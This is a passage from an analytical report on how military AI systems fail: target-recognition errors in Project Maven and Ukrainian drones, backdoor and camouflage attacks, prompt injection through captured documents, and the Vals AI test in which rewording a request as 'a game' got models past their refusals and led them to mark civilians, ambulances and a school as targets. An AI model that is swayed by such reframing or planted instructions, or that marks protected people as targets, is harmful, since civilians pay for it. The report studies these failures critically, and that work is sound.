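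Simpson gave no number of images, so the 25% is only a rough figure. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the failure. He was rightly more worried by the system's confidence than by its accuracy, because high scores gave an analyst reason to go ahead when low ones would have warned that something was wrong.

Developers can often correct overstated scores by dividing the raw numbers by a constant before applying the formula. With a constant of 2, the launcher's score in the earlier example falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and "launcher" remains the top label. But developers choose the constant by testing it on labelled images, so it suits only the conditions in those images. A constant fitted to oblique views would probably not have helped Simpson's program when the view changed. A detector can also be well calibrated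 and still useless. If a tenth of all vehicles are launchers, a model that gives every vehicle a launcher score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

The best-known military examples of distribution shift come from Project Maven. Its early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and a year later in Afghanistan they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where they had to pick out people against jungle rather than dry, dusty ground. People looked much the same in both places, so the models had presumably learned to rely on the contrast with the background.

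In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Few peacetime collections would contain many such tanks, since the fighting produced them. Manson told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), that the models were at first not adapted to tanks at all. American teams gathered more satellite images, including images of the long column heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. In 2021 and 2022 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

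Other shifts are slower and harder to notice. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies study for the US Air Force, mentions changing landscapes, dirt building up on a sensor and updates to a sensor's software. The committee adds that models cannot reliably detect when their input lies outside their training data, so they keep producing bounding boxes and confidence scores.

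More data would help, but armed forces often lack images from the angles they need. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted by Defense One on the Air Force test, blames such failures on collections with too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. A military may have vast amounts of overhead drone video but almost nothing from other angles, because nobody needed it before. Chinese or Russian missile launchers are also harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians, whom a carmaker can film by sending out more vehicles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones, but these can hardly show a feature that is missing from all the available images and descriptions.

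The military sometimes threw away data that could have been used to train recognition systems. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy provided the data after some resistance.

Labels can also be wrong. An annotator looking at a few grey pixels may have to guess whether a lorry carries rockets, and a model trained on these guesses will reproduce any consistent mistake in them. Tests will not reveal the mistake if the same annotators labelled the test images, because the test labels will contain it too. Random mistakes in the test labels make a model look less accurate than it is. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score only about 95%.

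### What Project Maven's accuracy figures measure

In December 2017, Maven deployed its first algorithm to the Middle East to find objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. After a week of combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Early Maven detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book.

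The two accounts may not conflict. They concern different places, and they may also measure different things. The first figure could be the share of real objects that the algorithm labelled correctly, while the second is the share of its detections that were wrong. One detector can produce both figures when real objects are rare.

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data comparing how well human analysts and Maven recognised tanks. The analysts identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to around 30% in snow. By 2026, Air Force Times was applying the same figures much more broadly, to objects in general rather than tanks and to "adverse conditions" rather than snow. Neither article says how many images the testers used, whether the analysts and Maven worked from the same ones, or how long the analysts had. The percentages also don't show how often the analysts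 or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

According to the review in The Economist, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, or 1,000 across an area ten kilometres by ten. Maven's precision can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many real targets the system found. The Pentagon has probably replaced the models that all these figures describe, and it does not seem to have published equivalent figures for the models of 2025 and 2026. Much of the public record also relies on Manson's interviews, so agreement between articles is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

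A correct detection can contribute to a wrong strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who later said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the label "vehicle" was correct and would have counted as a success in an accuracy test for vehicles, but treating the vehicle as a threat was a mistake.

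Shabibi also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

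This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software. In 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia, where strikes had previously required near certainty, an area of active hostilities. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026, Airwars version) notes that the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The figures count against any confident claim that Maven made strikes there safer, but they are weak evidence that it made them more dangerous.

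### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most of the newer figures come from Ukraine, and the highest are for terminal guidance, a narrower task than recognition. An operator picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone to keep that patch of the image centred during the last part of the flight. The software can do this without classifying the object. It can fail if smoke hides the patch or the tracker jumps to something similar nearby.

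The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports the most widely quoted estimate, which comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS estimates that terminal guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, from 10–20% to 70–80%. It also found that one or two drones per target are often enough, instead of the eight or nine needed before. The two claims are consistent, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means 1.3.

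The estimate comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and defence manufacturers, not from a count of launches under matched conditions, and some of the manufacturers sell guidance modules. Crews may also have used guided drones against different targets or in different weather from unguided ones. A large gain is still plausible, because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, when a guided drone no longer needs it. Most of the improvement would then come from compensating for lost radio links or unskilled pilots. The hits presumably include strikes on the wrong vehicle.

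Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times investigation, reports a direct-hit rate of more than 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone linked to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. This figure has the same limitation as the previous one, because the operator chooses the target and the drone completes the attack.

Results for finding targets automatically are less impressive. CSIS reports that the range of automatic recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, but this doesn't measure how often recognition fails. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no count, but as a manufacturer he had little reason to understate what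 the technology can do. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers interviewed leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently finds, selects and attacks its targets, but some newer drones apparently do more of this without an operator. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports analysts' claims that the Hornet drone can identify and track targets after being launched towards a general area. An analyst at the defence publisher Janes said that the drone's developers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. That should reduce distribution shift, at least until the equipment or its camouflage changes, but the analysts gave no hit rate or number of wrong targets. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant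 communication* warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Even a drone with a good detector would be dangerous if such an error sent it to search the wrong area.

American developers have struggled with the same task. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Algorithms trained on a large collection of images from the Indo-Pacific could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributed the disappointing results partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many types of drone, so the results do not show that the recognition problem is insoluble.

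### Deceiving a recognition system

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage hides the features that a model responds to, and a decoy displays them where there is no target. Both methods predate computers, and a disguise that deceives a person may not deceive a model. Altered patterns exploit a weakness peculiar to models, which can label an image differently after a change that a person would ignore. The National Academies chapter cites an experiment in which a classifier labeled an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

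Attackers can also corrupt the training data. In a backdoor attack, they plant examples that teach the model to respond to a particular trigger, such as a mark on a vehicle. The model performs normally until the trigger appears. The labels on the planted examples may all be correct, so checking them won't reveal the attack. Retraining a model on battlefield images gives the enemy another opportunity to corrupt the data, because the enemy controls part of what the sensors record.

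Evidence that these methods work outside the laboratory varies. Camouflage defeats detectors in combat, if Matviyuk's account is typical. CSIS reports that developers design Ukrainian models to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes, but The Decoder's summary gives no success rate. The stop-sign experiment used physical objects, but it tested a civilian classifier under controlled conditions. There seems to be no public record of an altered pattern or a planted trigger defeating a military recognition system in battle. This is only modestly reassuring, because an army would have good reasons to hide such a failure and might not recognise a backdoor as its cause.

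### Defences and their limits

The National Academies committee puts ordinary security first, because an attacker who cannot reach the training data or send test inputs to the model has fewer ways to manipulate it. These security measures do not protect against camouflage, which the enemy applies to its own equipment.

Tests on held-back images can reveal corrupted data that makes a model worse in general. They will not reveal a backdoor if none of the images contains the trigger, and the committee considers it infeasible to test every possible trigger. A trigger made of 25 black or white squares could take more than 33 million forms, even before an attacker varied its size or position. Red teams, whose members play the enemy, can find some weaknesses. Developers can then add the red team's attacks to the training examples, though this protects best against attacks the team thought of.

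The committee also recommends monitors that check a model's performance while it operates. Testers can plant a backdoor to see whether the monitor detects the change. But in combat a monitor can rarely check a label against what the object actually was, because people may never inspect it. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual images or a sudden change in the number of detections, and the committee's finding about unfamiliar data suggests that it will miss some of these signs.

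Retraining has been used in the field longer than any other defence. It made Maven useful in Ukraine, where, according to Kraus, American staff passed on 267 possible targets with the system's help on one day in 2022. No published figures compare a model's accuracy immediately before and after retraining, and the ten false detections per square kilometre show how much error remained.

### Where machines match or beat people

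Machines are clearly better than people at watching video for long periods. Manson described five people staring at drone footage all day and still missing a lot. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

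The analyst and the software processed the same footage, so the shepherd's case is a fair comparison in that respect. But it is a single case, and people probably remembered it because the analyst was slow. Nobody has published how many shepherds Maven missed, or how many rocks it labelled as shepherds, over the same number of hours.

Some recognition tasks may be easier with sound than with video. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening stations, detects drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. It is unclear from The Decoder's account of the CSIS report whether 1.6% of alarms are false or 1.6% of other sounds cause an alarm. The second would mean far more false alarms, because a microphone picks up many more tractors and motorcycles than drones.

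Speed and staffing have improved more clearly than accuracy. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the targeting and data platform that grew out of Project Maven, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison covers the whole targeting process, much of which is moving and combining information, and does not measure how many targets were correct.

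Some of Maven's developers make a stronger claim. One of them, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that a machine "can't be worse than a human". Another argued that Maven would have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The software was not used in either case, so both claims are about what it would have done. To test them, evaluators would have to give people and models the same footage with known contents, and count the missed targets and false detections for each. Bloomberg's tank figures are the nearest published result, and they show people doing better.

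## How language models fail in planning and target selection

Armed forces use language models mainly in headquarters, where much of the work is reading and writing. The models' mistakes are harder to count than those of a recognition model, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, because text can be wrong in many more ways than a label can.

### What the models do in a headquarters

The best-documented projects are American. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes several of them. Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3, drafts courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Anthropic's Claude summarises intelligence on a classified network. Thunderforge, a 2025 project of Scale AI, Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril, is a prototype intended to draft whole operation plans and play them out against a simulated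 enemy.

According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, American forces also used language models to identify targets and rank them by priority in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States credits its decision-support systems as a whole with about 1,000 targets a day in that war. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong targets a day.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this a language model did. An AFP report published on Space War cites the Washington Post's claim that Claude was being used inside the Maven Smart System, and neither Anthropic nor Palantir answered AFP's questions. The commentator benvanroo points out in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven already had separate models for imagery and for extracting names and places from text before Claude was added.

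A language model can call other programs. It writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model processes next. A mistake can therefore lead to an action, such as sending a message or changing a file, before anyone has read what the model wrote.

### Why the errors differ from a detector's

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each usually a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a number for each possible next piece and converts these numbers into probabilities with the same formula that recognition models use for their labels. The software then picks a piece at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

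Suppose a summary has reached the words "the building beside the depot is a", and the raw numbers for the next word are 2 for "warehouse", 1 for "barracks" and 0 for "school". The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, so eleven runs of the same request would produce "school" about once. Users can divide the raw numbers by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises "warehouse" to 87%, and one close to zero produces "warehouse" every time. That repeated answer may still be wrong, because the probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next in such a text, not whether it correctly describes the building.

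Models invent facts in the same way. When a report does not name the enemy unit, a model may supply a likely name. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that some error is unavoidable when output rests on statistical inference rather than checking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate. Accuracy varies by model and task, however, and scores in one military test described below ranged from 22% to 58%.

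Every word of a request affects a model's calculations, so a change of wording that a staff officer would think irrelevant can change the answer. A request can also contain a false assumption. If an officer asks for the three most important military targets in an image that contains only two, a model can most easily satisfy the request by adding a third that isn't there.

Language models also often perform worse as their input grows, and orders and their supporting documents are often very long. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that models make effective use of only a fraction of the text they can accept. The user gets no warning, because a summary that omits the one paragraph about a hospital reads as well as one that includes it.

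A language model receives the user's instructions and the material for analysis as a single stream of text, which an enemy can exploit. The enemy could plant a sentence in a document he expects the other side to capture, instructing any model that processes it to leave a certain brigade out of the summary. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (Help Net Security, 2025), an article on the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers given ten attempts to get past a model's safeguards with such methods. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The 50% figure does not come from military systems, but an army that feeds thousands of captured documents to a model gives its enemy far more than ten attempts.

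Small errors also compound over a long task. A plan that depends on ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, has about a 60% chance of getting every step right.

### The Vals AI study

The most detailed public test of current models in target selection is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026). Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates models, and its customers include parts of the US government. Its researchers tested 14 models, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model would take a small part in a weapon system. They did not ask any model to order a strike, because models usually refuse.

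For the first of three tests, the researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, villagers, journalists, medics and ambulances. They asked the models to mark targets in images taken from almost 200 camera positions. On a plain request, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned an empty list.

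Rewording the requests usually overcame the refusals. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that GPT-6 Astra marked targets in 92% of responses when the researchers said the scene came from a video game, up from 6%. None of the requests triggered a classifier, a separate program that developers use to block dangerous requests.

The marks were often on people and vehicles that the law of war protects. In published examples, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in one scene, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. These examples prove that such errors occur but do not give a rate. The 71% and 92% figures count any response with a mark, whether right or wrong.

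In the second test, a model looked at a series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. If it reported people, it then received an image of the same place after a strike. Most models carried on after seeing casualties. Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children before it refused to continue, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. In one fixed sequence of images, it refused about 90% of the time, but only about 20% when the researchers restyled the images as game graphics without changing the people or vehicles shown. Its refusals therefore depended on visual style, which is irrelevant to who would be hit.

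### The school at Minab

The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that databases did not exchange data. The Vals AI test does not show that any language model chose the school.

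The photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall that had separated the school from the complex for years. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted the school as marked if a model's box covered the building or its chosen point fell inside the outline. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* gives the results for OpenAI's three models. The table lists them with those of Opus 5.5 and two results from the drone test.

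| Test and model | Plain request | "It's a game" |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images, any target marked: GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Drone images, any target marked: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Minab, school marked: Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% (22 of 32) | 72% (23 of 32) |
| Minab, school marked: three OpenAI models | 0%, 0%, 0% | 28%, 34%, 41% |

The zeros for OpenAI's models more likely reflect refusals and empty lists, which could not include the school, than an ability to tell a school from a barracks. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison because the models mostly answered. OpenAI's models still did better there than Opus 5.5, but the best of them marked the school in more than a quarter of responses.

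With 22 marks in only 32 trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, and the one extra mark in the game condition is meaningless. The scoring may also have counted some loose boxes drawn around the whole complex, including the school, which is a different error from singling out the school.

The models' behaviour changed quickly between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Anthropic's change to the rewritten "constitution" it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave and no longer emphasises peacefulness. The timing fits, but Anthropic will have changed much else between the two versions. An army can therefore learn little about how the next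 version will behave by testing the current one.

### What the simulation shows about fielded systems

Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military work. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that the study assesses Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in any real operation. The researchers tested commercial models, and armed forces may receive different versions. According to a Congressional Research Service finding reported in 24tv.ua's *Это доступно каждому*, the Pentagon does not yet use frontier models directly in autonomous weapons.

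The refusal figures apply least to military use. A company that wants to keep its model out of a terrorist's drone needs the model to refuse, but an army that has bought a model to mark targets would consider the same refusal a reliability failure and would presumably ask the developer to remove it. The model would still have to mark the right targets, and the Minab result is more informative about that than the drone percentages.

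Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate a model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that performs acceptably in a static test may behave very differently under those conditions. Their argument also applies to bad test results. A database of protected sites might remove a school from the target list before any officer saw it, or a hurried officer might approve a target that he would have questioned with more time. The Vals AI study can therefore refute a claim that leading general-purpose models reliably distinguish schools from military buildings, but it does not measure Maven's error rate.

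Drinkall thinks it is plausible that faults in public models persist in versions retrained for military use, because developers struggle to remove what a model has already learned. Nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers can currently check this.

Language models could also cause harm by mislabeling training data. Delays and weak onboard computers make it hard to guide a drone in real time with a general-purpose model, and UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate risk in using such models to label battlefield footage in bulk. Developers would then train small recognition models on those labels. If the language model had labeled ambulances as targets, the smaller models would learn to do the same.

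### Reading an operation order: MilSCORE

Planning requires a model to find facts in several documents and combine them. MilSCORE, a test that Palnitkar and colleagues published in January 2026, measures this with more than 100 questions about a single training scenario. Two of MilSCORE's authors work at the US Army Research Laboratory. Military and mapping experts wrote the questions and reference answers, which draw on 50 maps, an operation order and data on unit positions. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether a model recognises that a mission cannot succeed.

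The researchers ran four models on 60 of the questions. Each model had to list the available files, open the relevant ones and give a final answer within ten steps.

| Questions (20 of each) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one source | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Several facts from one source | 60% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Facts from several sources | 75% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
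| All | 58% | 52% | 27% | 22% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, came first and did best on the questions meant to be hardest. The step limit explains much of this. Sonnet 4.5 often ran out of steps because it tended to describe its plan before opening any file, and the researchers counted every unfinished answer as wrong. On questions that looked easy, models often skipped the files and answered from what they had learned in training. Some of those answers were made up, and others failed because they were not in the required format.

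The scores therefore measure a model together with the software around it, and a higher limit might have reversed the order. They are still relevant to a headquarters, which would also have to limit time and cost. But a model that stops without answering is much less dangerous than one that answers from memory, because the staff can see that they have no answer. Separate totals for these two failures would have been useful.

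There are other reasons to treat the results as preliminary. The paper describes its counts as estimates and is inconsistent about which models it covers. It gives no score for human planners. The marking was crude and could fail a right answer in unexpected words or pass a muddled one that contained the expected phrase. All four models are now at least a generation old.

### Choosing targets in simulated crises

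In simulations from October 2025, Drinkall put language models in command of six fictional countries fighting an air war over 14 turns, with the same model making the decisions for all six. On each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30, then received a summary of what the others had done. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in versions set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

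Half of the options on the menu were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
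| 95% confidence interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region had no detectable effect on that number, and the models did not differ reliably in how often they struck dual-use targets.

The six countries made 252 choices in each simulation (6 × 14 × 3). Random choices from the menu would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models strongly avoided them. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with so many strikes may still have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, so the results show more about how the models differ from each other than about how any of them would compare with a general.

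Strikes on civilian sites were unevenly spread across simulations. Gemini averaged 0.90 per simulation, or 27 in total, but all of them occurred in about five of its 30 simulations, roughly five in each. In the simulations where they struck civilian sites, Llama averaged about five strikes and GPT-4o between four and five. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they attacked any civilian sites, and much less in how many they attacked when they did. A team that ran Gemini ten times would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

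Expected harm also rose during the simulations. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average was 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. One explanation is that each turn's summary reminded the model of earlier strikes, which made it more likely to continue with further strikes. But the war had also grown worse by then, and human players might have escalated too.

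Drinkall adapted his method from an early 2024 study in which researchers at Georgia Tech, Stanford and other institutions put five models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in charge of fictional countries. According to Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024), the models started arms races and in some cases used nuclear weapons, and the researchers judged them far more aggressive than people tend to be in similar situations. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is poor evidence of what current models would do, though it is still a reason to run such tests on them.

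### Where the models do well

Some of the favourable evidence comes from developers. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its models on finding people from fragmentary information, which is work that intelligence analysts do. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that on some tasks the models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could. Anthropic had mixed motives, because the results advertise its models and also support its case for controls on their misuse.

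Faster analysis could also help protect civilians. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection developed a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, and used an AI assistant called AskSage. The Pentagon says these tools cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, which would reduce an hour's work to about two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not show the information was right. Both objections are fair, although staff who can check sites faster may check some they would otherwise have skipped.

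Some evidence suggests that models can state the law correctly. In December 2025, a user of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new chatbot, described to it a commander who orders a second missile at two survivors of a strike on a suspected drug boat. The chatbot replied that the order was clearly illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it. This account comes from a Reddit post, but Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was* notes that a military source told the news site Straight Arrow News that they had received a similar answer.

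That user had asked directly whether the actions broke the rules. The models in Drinkall's simulations had to choose actions themselves, which is a harder test of the same knowledge. A headquarters could therefore ask a second model whether each proposed strike is legal, but this review would add little if the first model had described a school to the second as a barracks.

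## How bad data and linked systems spread errors

A system can fail even when every component works, because most components rely on information they did not produce and cannot check. The American strike on the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent example.

### The database entry for the school

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to the legal publication Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The American targeting database still listed the building as a military facility. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, reported that officers at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in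 the Middle East, used this old data to create the coordinates for the strike.

Staff had several chances to correct the entry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in later years, and nobody changed the entry. The targeting staff were using imagery about seven years old, which would date it to around 2019. Commercial satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) suggest that the new walls and entrances were complete by 2017, so even the old imagery should have shown a school. The label was probably more out of date than the imagery.

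The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. GAO said in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the most important targets there.

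*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the platform for developing targets displayed alerts to re-verify old data, and that commanders disregarded them to move quickly. CNN's sources also said that a senior officer had to approve such a site before it was added to the strike list. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

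On this evidence, the equipment worked as intended. The platform displayed its alerts, and the missiles flew to the coordinates officers had given them, as the bomb at Kandahar did in 2001.

### What officials have disclosed

The United States has not published its investigation, so most of these details come from officials who spoke anonymously. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials meant to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The closest thing to a public American finding is a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes him as saying on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike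 with an American missile.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders also did not order the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence on a strike. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was supposed to replace that stage.

The latest official findings come from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, in a report dated 14 September. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It held that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed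 war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it adequately. The anonymous American accounts focus on the old database entry, but if the mission is right, that entry explains only part of the decision to strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

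The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that nobody had produced a final count of the dead. The Minab prosecutor gave the fullest breakdown, which DeCamp (2026) reproduces in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Early press reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave higher totals.

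| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as Aydogan reports it | 182 | 168 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | at least 175 | "scores" |
| Los Angeles Times, June | nearly 200 | about 120 |

Gulf News gives the state media's 168 as the total death toll, not the number of children, so someone may have confused the two early on. The figures of 156 and 157 are the best supported because they nearly agree and the prosecutor's total includes a breakdown of who died.

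### What AI did in the campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Cooper has said publicly that his forces used advanced AI tools. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The rate of 1,000 a day that commentators often quote applies to the first 24 hours.

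The evidence for Claude's involvement comes from press reports. The Washington Post cited unnamed sources for its claim that Maven used Claude. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be true if Claude ranked or summarised targets that analysts had already entered. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* makes this plausible because it describes analysts entering targets years before a war, sometimes without anyone reviewing them again. No public evidence shows that Claude recommended the school.

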